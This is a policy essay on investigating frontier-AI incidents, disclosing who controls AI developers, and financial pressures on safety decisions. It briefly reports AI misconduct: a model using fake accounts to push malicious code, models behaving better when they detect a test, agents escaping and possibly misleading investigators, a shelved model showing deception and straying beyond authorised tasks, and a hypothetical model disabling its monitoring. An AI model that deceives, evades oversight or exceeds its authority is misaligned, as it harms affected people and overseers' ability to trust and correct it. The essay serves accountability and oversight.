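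A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. Good test results cannot settle that disagreement, so proof that a model has been fixed should also include monitoring of its ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test.

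### Models that disappear before an inquiry ends

NTSB investigations often take one to two years, and a frontier developer may have replaced its model several times by then. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model weeks after the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Taking a dangerous model out of service is sensible, but an encrypted copy can still be evidence. Just as aircraft operators have to preserve wreckage, AI developers could be required to keep the model, its scaffolding and the test environment, and to let investigators run them without internet access.

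A finding about a retired model is still useful if the model's successors share its training methods or safeguards. The inquiry should test the current model for the same behaviour. It should also publish early findings within weeks, because findings first published after a two-year investigation would mostly be of historical interest.

### Scarce expertise

Ortega's proposal depends on a government agency having the technical capacity for such investigations, but the paper leaves the question of whether one would outside its scope. The Hugging Face transcripts were too long for three expert investigators to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled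 them.

Borrowing company engineers, as the NTSB does, would help, since nine OpenAI researchers gave Wijk and colleagues useful explanations. An agency could also contract with groups such as METR and use a different developer's model to analyse the logs. Both would be expensive. The METR team took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits in six days. Without its own budget for this work, a public investigator would depend on the company it was investigating.

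### Findings that could help attackers

A thorough account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack. Attackers also target investigators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March 2026 and tried to reach its internal data in May, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An agency that held several developers' logs and models would attract more capable attackers, so sensitive material should stay on the developer's premises where possible.

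Secrecy justified by security can also expand to protect commercial interests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both as grounds for withholding information from the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a risk assessment rather than an incident inquiry, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. OpenAI likewise cited intellectual property when it limited how many extracts from the agents' reasoning Wijk and colleagues could quote.

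*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* recommends the usual approach, which is to give different audiences different amounts of detail. In aviation, for example, the NTSB may publish relevant parts of a cockpit recording's transcript but not the audio. Another good idea comes from METR's terms with Anthropic, which allowed METR to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. Those terms were better than the ones for an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review altogether, although it removed nothing.

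### Rules for investigation and repair

A standard should take the decision to investigate away from the developer. An inquiry could open automatically when an agent breaks into an outsider's system or disables its developer's monitoring, with a short review to screen out trivial cases. The investigator could open other inquiries at its discretion, including at the request of an affected party. It would also set the questions and dates each inquiry covers, and could extend both if the evidence pointed beyond them.

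Developers would have to keep the records of an incident, the model involved, and everything needed to run it. Investigators would get complete logs, interviews with staff, and the right to run both the original model and its current successor. They should be able to choose the transcripts themselves, since OpenAI's first selection turned out to be too narrow.

The investigator would publish early findings within about 30 days and a full report within perhaps six months. Developers could request redactions, but the investigator would decide whether to make them, and would state what kind of information was removed and whether the conclusions relied on it. Other developers would receive the technical warning without having to wait for either report.

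Within 30 days of the full report, the developer would send the regulator a plan that set out a repair, a deadline and a test for each cause. Someone outside the company would run each test enough times to distinguish a real improvement from luck, and the developer would report on the model's behaviour in ordinary use for several months afterwards. The developer would also have to repeat the tests on its next major model. If a repair failed or was late, the regulator could stop the kind of run that had caused the incident until the developer fixed the problem. Developers can bear short stops. OpenAI, for example, halted training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, according to the Chartered Governance Institute. The regulator would close the case only when the evidence showed that the repairs worked, and it would publish that evidence with the same limits on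 redaction.

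## Disclosing who controls an AI company

A regulator may stop one kind of run until a repair works, but the developer itself makes most decisions about its models, including whether to train a model, let staff use it, release it or withdraw it. Governance disclosure should show who can approve, delay or stop a model at each point, and who can remove that person.

The power to remove people matters because a safety officer who can veto a release has little independence if the chief executive can dismiss them at will. A board may be able to remove the chief executive, and whoever elects the board may be able to replace its members. A useful disclosure identifies who holds this power at each level, up to the people nobody can remove.

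### Formal power and power in practice

Formal power is what a charter, contract or policy allows someone to do. Power in practice also depends on whether they are willing to use that formal power and whether others will cooperate.

OpenAI's board had formal power over its chief executive in November 2023, when a nonprofit controlled the business. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes what followed. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his post as board chairman and quit the same day. By the next day, investors and employees were pressing the board to bring both men back. On 20 November Microsoft, a major investor, announced that it would hire them to run a new research lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then threatened to follow them unless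 the board reinstated both and resigned. Altman returned within five days, under a new board that kept only one of the four directors who had stayed on after the dismissal.

The crisis is good evidence that governance structure alone is a poor predictor of how a company will act. An accurate chart of OpenAI's governance in October 2023 would have shown that the board could dismiss Altman, and a reader would have expected a dismissal to last. But the chart would have left out that an investor could offer jobs to the entire staff, and how many of them would be willing to leave.

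But the board's formal power did make a difference. The directors could not have removed Altman for even a day without it, and he and Brockman at first returned without board seats. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety, so the crisis also didn't test whether a board can stop a dangerous model.

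A standard should therefore cover both formal powers and their use. Each year, a developer would report how often anyone used a power to delay or stop a model, and whether anyone overruled that decision. If a safety committee never objected, readers couldn't tell from the record whether it had no reason to object or was afraid to. They could at least see when a company had overruled its own committee.

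### What to disclose

The disclosure should cover eight subjects:

- **Voting control:** everyone who controls at least 5% of the votes, including votes they cast on behalf of others, and the share of the company each of them owns.
- **Board seats:** who fills each seat, who can remove its holder, which seats are vacant and who breaks a tie.
- **Overlapping boards:** anyone who sits on both a body that oversees the company and a body that it oversees.
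- **Amendment:** who can change the arrangements, by what majority, and whose consent they can do without.
- **The safety executive:** the named person responsible for safety, whom they report to and who can dismiss them.
- **The safety committee:** its members, whether it can stop a model or only give advice, and who can overrule it.
- **The route to the board:** which incidents must reach the directors, how quickly and through whom.
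- **Changes:** public notice when any of these arrangements changes.

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a voluntary draft for companies' public reports, includes some of the same questions: where ultimate authority lies, which director is responsible for AI, and what thresholds bring a problem to the board's attention. Knowing the thresholds would help establish who was at fault after an event like the Medicare breach. If directors should have been told within two days and were not, the failure lies below the board, whereas the board is responsible if it was told and did nothing.

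### Anthropic's October 2026 filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for a public share offering, explains in detail who holds voting power and who elects the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under the structure described in the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

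In practice, the trust elects four directors and the founders' share of the vote decides the other three seats, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Public shareholders hold the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot outvote the founders when the founders are united. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

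A list of Anthropic's largest owners would give the wrong impression of who controls it. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and 847 million shares are about 5% of the company. The seven founders together therefore own roughly a tenth of the company, but they have most of the votes. Counting only share ownership would also miss some of the chief executive's votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

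The trust's majority may also be weaker than it looks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post of 7 October, reported that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and that the chief executive, Amodei, could break ties. If the three trust-appointed directors had disagreed with the other three, he would have had the deciding vote. A standard should therefore require companies to disclose vacancies and tie-breaking rules along with the number of seats.

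Trustees choose their successors by majority vote after notifying a board committee, and they serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, so readers should know who proposed each one.

The trust's independence also depends on who can change its rules. Anthropic described the trust's purpose in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Its outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. But the trust agreement remained private. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026),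 a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of shares that votes only on certain limited matters. In 2023, OpenAI's executives and staff prevailed over the board by threatening to leave. On Mowshowitz's reading, a similar coalition at Anthropic could prevail by voting. This is a sensible protection against trustees who behave badly, but the trust is weakest when founders and staff agree, and both may favour a launch that would raise the value of their shares.

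The prospectus is much less clear about who decides whether to release a model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such a decision. The trust does not make it either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management under the filing. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave deployment decisions to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Readers should not have to combine a prospectus with a voluntary policy to find out who can stop a model's release.

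Anthropic also redacted large parts of its commercial agreements, including the revenue targets tied to some of Google's funding. Securities rules allow companies to redact confidential details that are not material. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, though this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. A disclosure standard could let the company keep prices secret but require it to say whether any contract lets an outsider delay, demand or block a model.

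The public first heard of the special share for Anthropic's founders through leaks. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described the plan, citing two unnamed people. A later article in The Information, *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve it. A private company can change who controls it without telling the public, even if its models have millions of users.

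In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, Moini proposes that large private developers file the same reports as listed companies. The duty would depend on measures such as revenue or valuation, not only on the number of shareholders. This would be a good way to disclose ownership and major contracts using existing forms. However, Moini does not present it as a safety regime, and Anthropic's filing shows that a company can complete those forms without making clear who decides on a release.

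### OpenAI's foundation and public benefit corporation

OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

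At the level below, Stokel-Walker writes, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The public therefore knows more about who can approve or stop a release at OpenAI than it could learn from Anthropic's prospectus. It knows about the committee's power because a state official negotiated and published the terms.

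Many foundation directors also sit on the company's board, which weakens the foundation's control. When the foundation considers removing a company director, the people deciding may be judging themselves. OpenAI has reduced this problem in two cases. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

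It is harder to find out how these powers work in practice. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit-law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because so little has to be public. A yearly record would show whether the committee had ever used its power to halt a release, and whether it had learned of a model's problems early enough to do so. OpenAI should also state how far that power extends. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test. The committee's power over releases might not cover such tests, but its power over safety procedures could.

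### A developer inside a larger company

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's most capable models, belongs to Alphabet, a publicly traded company. Every year, Alphabet must disclose its major shareholders, its directors and the work of the board's committees. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with extra votes that together give them a majority of the vote, so they can elect the whole board. The board appoints the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who oversees DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis.

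Alphabet's disclosure of who holds control at the top is as good as Anthropic's. But Alphabet also runs a search engine, an advertising business and a driverless-car company, and the rules require it to describe oversight of the whole group, not of one AI laboratory. Google's February 2025 safety framework gave three internal councils as examples of bodies that might review the company's response when a model approached a dangerous capability. It did not specify which council would make the final decision, or whether Pichai or Hassabis could overrule it.

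Meta has a shorter chain of control because Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and also controls a majority of the votes, so nobody can remove him without his consent. Meta discloses this plainly, and more detail about its committees would not change who controls the company.

When an AI developer is part of a larger group, a standard should apply to the part of the business that builds the models. The parent company would name the people who decide on training, internal use and release, and any executive elsewhere in the group who can overrule them. Otherwise, a company could avoid most governance disclosure by moving its AI laboratory into a bigger business.

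### Whether to disclose individual release decisions

On 28 September 2026, the public learned from the press that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

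The decision to hold back a commercially important model shortly before its launch is better evidence about OpenAI's safeguards than any organisation chart. To judge what it shows about control, a reader would also need to know who made it. If the safety committee forced it on reluctant executives, the committee has real power. If the chief executive made it on the advisory group's recommendation, a future chief executive could decide differently.

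Relying on the press also gives a biased sample, because a company has much more reason to hide that it released a model over a safety team's written objection than that it put safety before a launch. Outsiders could hear about three models that a company shelved, but never about a fourth that it released and should have shelved.

Publishing every decision to hold back a model, immediately and in full, could make companies less careful. If each decision became a news story about the model's defects, executives would have a reason to avoid formal reviews or to describe safety problems as scheduling problems. Rivals would learn about product plans, and at a listed company the news could also move the share price before the tests were finished.

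California requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, and the EU code of practice requires a report on a model before it goes on the European market. Neither rule requires a report on a shelved model, although staff may go on using it and its agents may still be able to reach the internet.

A reasonable compromise would have developers report certain decisions confidentially to the regulator first, within 14 days. These would include any formal decision to shelve or delay a model on safety grounds, and any decision to release or keep using one despite an objection from the safety executive or committee. The developer would name who decided, give the reasons and say whether the model was still used internally. Ordinary delays, such as a week to fix a bug, would not need to be reported.

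The public would get less information, and would get it later. When a developer releases a model, its transparency report would name the person or body that approved the release and disclose any unresolved objection. For a shelved model, the developer would publish a short account after six months or when it released a successor, whichever came first. Under that rule, OpenAI would have explained the GPT-6.1 decision in November, when it launched GPT-6.2, even if no journalist had found out about it.

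### Responsibility in other industries

The table compares how much companies must reveal about who is in charge under the two main AI regimes and in other regulated industries.

| Rule | What the company must set out | Who sees it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proxy statement | The board's leadership structure and its role in overseeing risk | The public, every year | Who takes a particular decision |
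| Accountable executive (US aviation) | One person with final authority over operations | The FAA | Who can remove that person |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Each senior manager's duties, and a map of how they fit together | The regulators; a public register lists the managers | Most individual decisions |
| SB 53 (California) | "Internal governance practices" that ensure the developer carries out its safety framework | The public, with redactions | Votes, board seats and powers of removal |
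| EU code of practice | Who oversees, manages, monitors and checks the most serious risks | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Owners and their powers |

Since 2010, the proxy statement that a listed American company sends shareholders before they vote has had to describe the board's role in overseeing risk. But a company can comply by writing that the full board oversees risk with help from its committees, which is true of almost every company. Under the SEC's more specific 2023 cybersecurity rule, a company's annual report must identify any board committee that oversees cyber risk, explain how the committee is informed about it, and describe the expertise of the managers responsible. Requiring the same disclosures for frontier AI would be a simple improvement.

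The FAA's rules on safety management systems prevent an airline from giving responsibility for safety to someone without power. The airline must identify an accountable executive who has final authority over its operations, controls the money and staff those operations need, and remains ultimately responsible for safety. The FAA extended these rules to certain aircraft manufacturers in 2024. By this test, a head of AI safety who cannot delay a launch or obtain computing power for more tests is not accountable for safety. At most developers, the accountable executive would be the chief executive. But the chief executive usually wants the launch too, so a developer also needs a committee that can block it.

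Britain's regime for senior bankers is the best model for the internal part of the disclosure. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to hold senior bankers responsible for failures because the bankers could call decisions collective or claim ignorance. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has needed regulators' approval and a written statement of responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of these responsibilities and its reporting lines, so that regulators can spot gaps. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's failed 2018 computer migration, which locked customers out of their accounts.

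After the Medicare breach, a map like this would have shown whose job it was to tell Services Australia, or that nobody had been assigned that job.

The British system also relies on regulators who can approve, question and fine managers. No AI regulator has such powers over a frontier developer's executives, so a map would at first serve only as disclosure. Companies could also use it to shift blame to a junior manager. A standard could prevent that by applying aviation's test to every entry, so that nobody is listed as responsible for a decision they have no authority to make. The public version should name executives and directors but list more junior staff by job title, since employees who stop popular products may face harassment.

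### What SB 53 and the EU code require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the governance practices that ensure these processes happen. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

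These duties cover the right decisions but don't require the company to identify who makes them. A developer could write that "senior leadership" reviews each assessment, and readers would not know whether that meant a safety committee or the head of sales. Directors and officers must receive a summary, at least once a quarter, of concerns that staff have raised through an internal channel, but the law has no similar requirement for incidents that the company finds itself.

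The EU code of practice is more precise about roles. A company that signs it must assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, for managing them, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for checking independently that the system works. The code suggests a board committee for oversight and an internal audit head for the independent check. Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This comes close to a responsibilities map, and it separates those who manage a risk from those who check their work. But while the AI Office receives the full framework, a company must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The code also does not cover the shareholders and trustees above the board.

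Fan and Nguyen would go further and amend corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups. A committee would give every developer an obvious place to report bad news, but it might achieve little if the chief executive's allies filled it or if it could only advise. OpenAI's foundation, Anthropic's trust and Google's councils differ so much that lawmakers should first make companies disclose what each body can do. The disclosures would give lawmakers evidence about which powers a compulsory committee needs.

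### How to avoid boilerplate

A disclosure rule can produce long documents that readers learn little from. Mowshowitz describes filings like Anthropic's as mostly repetitive boilerplate, though he adds that the important parts still matter. Partnership on AI likewise warns that readers are unlikely to find long descriptions of internal structures material.

Disclosure questions should require a name, a number, a date, or a yes or no, so that companies cannot answer vaguely. For example, a company asked who can overrule its safety committee could not reply that "the board takes safety seriously." The table shows part of a responsibilities map for a fictional developer, including the record of use.

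| Decision | Who decides | Who can stop it | Who can overrule the stop | Stops in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a major training run | Head of research | Safety executive | Chief executive | None |
| Give test agents live internet access | Head of evaluations | Safety executive | Nobody | Two, both upheld |
| Let all staff use a new model | Chief executive | Safety committee | Full board | None |
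| Release a model | Chief executive | Safety committee | Full board | One, overruled on 9 March |

The map would fit on two pages. It would show, for example, that the safety executive has real authority over tests but not over training, and that the board overruled its own committee in March. The company could add its reasons for that decision. An investigator could later compare the map with what happened, but couldn't do the same with a statement about the company's values.

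A yearly statement from a company's overseers would add a second point of view. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A standard could require such a body to state in its own words whether it got the information it asked for and whether it objected to any decision. Management could request redactions for security but should not be able to edit the statement.

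The map also has to stay up to date. Listed American companies generally have four business days to announce a director's departure, and the same deadline would suit the sudden loss of a safety executive or a trustee. Planned changes should be announced in advance. A developer that wants to create a share with a majority of the votes, or let its chief executive overrule the safety committee, could publish the proposal 30 days before it takes effect, so that regulators, staff and customers have time to object.

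## Disclosing financial incentives

A responsibilities map shows who can stop a release, but not how much money they would lose by stopping it. For example, a safety executive who can veto a release might own no shares in the company or $50 million worth. Financial incentives exist at three levels. Individuals receive salaries, bonuses and equity (shares or rights to shares). The company needs revenue, owes money to suppliers, and depends on its largest customers and investors. Outside evaluators may receive fees, free computing credits or equity from the developers whose models they assess.

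Supporters of disclosure argue that money can bias a decision to release a model or report an incident, and that outsiders cannot see how much money is involved. They also argue that if outsiders could see this, they would correct for the bias or push companies to reduce it. The evidence is weakest for this last claim.

### Whether money biases safety decisions

The best evidence on financial incentives comes from outside AI. In 2016 Colette DeJong and colleagues found that American doctors who had accepted even one meal from a drug company, typically worth less than $20, prescribed the promoted drug more often than other doctors did. Sales representatives may have bought meals for doctors who already liked the drug, so this association doesn't show that the meals changed what doctors prescribed.

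More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories began to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the fee may explain only part of the result.

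Nobody has run such an experiment at an AI developer, but the sums there are much larger than the price of a doctor's lunch. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold a reported $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). Holdings vary widely, and at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026).

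Many people at these companies probably do care more about the mission than the money, as one objection holds, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that AI workers are putting money first. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. A candidate who cares mostly about money could easily give a good answer.

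Anthropic's seven founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their stock. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) notes that the pledges are not legally binding and puts each stake at $21 billion to $30 billion. Even a founder who had given away 80% would lose at least $42 million if the share price fell by 1%. That equals 30 years of the $1.4 million salary that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, now receive. A founder who plans to donate shares may also want the share price to stay high so that the charities get more.

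The size of a financial stake is a poor measure of temptation unless readers can compare it with the person's other income. A billionaire may barely notice $42 million, while someone with a mortgage and $2 million in shares may think hard about losing $200,000.

### An invented safety reviewer

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a safety reviewer at a publicly traded AI developer earns $400,000 a year and owns $6 million of its shares. The reviewer has found that a new model sometimes disables its monitoring, and the reviewer can recommend delaying the launch by three months. Investors expect the launch this quarter, and the share price would fall by 8% if it were delayed.

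The delay would cost the reviewer 8% of $6 million, or $480,000, which is more than a year's salary. If the reviewer also had an $80,000 bonus that depended on an on-time launch, the cost would rise to $560,000.

Shares also give the reviewer a reason to be careful, because a disaster would lower the share price too. Suppose the launch carries a 2% chance of a disaster that would halve the price. The reviewer's expected loss from launching is 2% of $3 million, or $60,000, which is an eighth of what the delay would cost them, even without counting the bonus. The two losses would be equal if the chance of disaster were 16%, since 16% of $3 million is $480,000. The reviewer's shares would therefore give them a financial reason to object only if the risk were above 16%, although few people would accept even a 16% chance of a disaster that hurt the public.

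The result depends heavily on the assumed fall in price. If a delay cut the price by only 1%, the reviewer would lose $60,000 and the incentives would balance. If the price recovered before the reviewer was allowed to sell, the delay would cost the reviewer nothing. A reviewer can also do the right thing even when it means losing money.

A company cannot predict how investors will react, but it can report how much a reviewer would lose if the share price fell by 10%, as a multiple of their salary. This reviewer would lose $600,000, or 1.5 years' salary. Someone on the same salary with $44 million in shares would lose 11 years' salary.

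### What existing rules reveal about pay

Item 402 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires public companies to disclose what they pay their chief executive, their chief financial officer and usually their three other highest-paid executive officers. The disclosures cover salary, bonuses, stock, options and severance terms.

Anthropic's tables show both the value and the limits of this rule. In 2025 the Amodeis each received $654,167 in salary, plus stock and options that the filing values at about $13 million. Gerut calculates that the same grants would be worth about $330 million, 25 times as much, if the company were worth $2 trillion. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a third figure, from a prospectus that Reuters saw before the public filing. A rule meant to reveal incentives should require people to disclose the current value of everything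 they hold, since a grant's value on the day the company made it is a poor guide to how much a later decision could cost them.

The other five founders, including the chief science officer and the chief compute officer, do not appear in the pay tables because Anthropic does not count them as executive officers. Gerut infers from their share counts that they got the same awards as the Amodeis. A standard for AI should cover anyone who can approve or stop a model, whatever their title.

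Item 402(s) comes closer to addressing biased decisions. It covers pay for all employees and requires a company to discuss its pay policies if they create risks "reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect" on the company. The SEC's examples include a bonus that staff earn on completing a task whose risk lasts much longer. A launch bonus at an AI developer fits that description well. But a company that sees no such risk does not have to say anything, and harm to outsiders counts only if it also hurts the company. There is little evidence that the rule has changed pay.

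Banking rules cover more of the people whose incentives matter. Under Pillar 3 of the Basel framework, the international rules on what banks must publish, a bank discloses pay for its senior managers and its other "material risk-takers". It reports the number of people in each group, their fixed and variable pay, the amount deferred, and its spending on guaranteed bonuses, signing awards and severance. It must also explain how it keeps the pay of risk and compliance staff independent of the businesses they oversee. An AI developer could give the same explanation for its safety reviewers in a paragraph. It is hard to tell whether these disclosures made banks more careful, since regulators introduced them at around the same time as rules that made banks defer bonuses.

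Voluntary guidance for AI has started to address pay. Partnership on AI's draft recommendations suggest that companies describe how the results of their AI strategy affect executives' performance evaluations, including any penalties for breaching commitments on responsible AI. This would show whether executives are penalized for releasing an unsafe model, but not how much a reviewer's shares are worth.

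The main objection to disclosing pay is privacy. Publishing a mid-level reviewer's wealth could expose that person to fraud or harassment, and employees might avoid safety work to keep their finances private. Banks deal with this by publishing totals for groups. AI safety teams are smaller, and in a group of three, each person could infer a lot about the other two from the average. A developer could publish figures only for groups of at least ten and send individual figures to the regulator in confidence. Top executives have a weaker claim to privacy, since listed companies already publish their pay.

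### What Anthropic's listing revealed about the company

Before Anthropic filed to go public, outsiders learned about its finances mostly from leaks and other companies' accounts. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon had disclosed a stake worth roughly $74 billion. The prospectus and its amendments then disclosed Anthropic's revenue, losses, cash, debts and the terms of its largest contracts.

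*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in future spending, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. An amendment of 10 November raised this to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

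A single total doesn't show how much of the spending the company could avoid. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of it non-cancellable. The table combines the minimums in Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, with the exit terms in Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

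| Supplier | Commitment | When Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | After a similar breach by Microsoft, or in part if Microsoft never delivers some of the capacity |
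| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic needs very high revenue to pay these bills. The $70.7 billion due within a year is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. A developer in that position has a strong reason to keep releasing models that customers will pay more for. The bills do not by themselves make a delayed launch more expensive, because Anthropic owes the minimums whether or not it launches anything.

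The accounts also show that Anthropic can afford to wait. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover about two years of payments at that rate with no revenue, leaving aside its other costs. It has since raised $81.3 billion in its share offering and $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If Anthropic claimed it could not survive a three-month delay, anyone could check the claim against these figures.

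Some of the pressure comes from investors who are also suppliers. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing, but can defer part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. Broadcom will lend up to $42 billion at 9% interest, and Anthropic can only use the loan to rent chips from Broadcom, Rijo reports. Zinner writes that Anthropic has historically exceeded Google's revenue targets, but the targets are redacted, so readers cannot tell whether holding back one model would put Google's financing at risk.

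The prospectus also describes incentives in words. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a sales document vetted by lawyers, so it may understate how much the company would sacrifice. But it shows what Anthropic wanted investors to expect, and the company may find it harder to disappoint them later.

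Even a stock market listing leaves gaps in financial disclosure. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 business relationships, only four of which appeared by name in both. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus does not name Akamai. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same loan notes also differ by $15.7 billion.

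### Accounts from private developers

OpenAI has no public filing of its own. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of computing contracts by the investor newsletter AIStockWire, puts OpenAI's at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. For most of OpenAI's contracts, nobody has disclosed whether the company can cancel, so outsiders cannot judge how badly it would need the revenue from a model that its safety committee wanted to stop.

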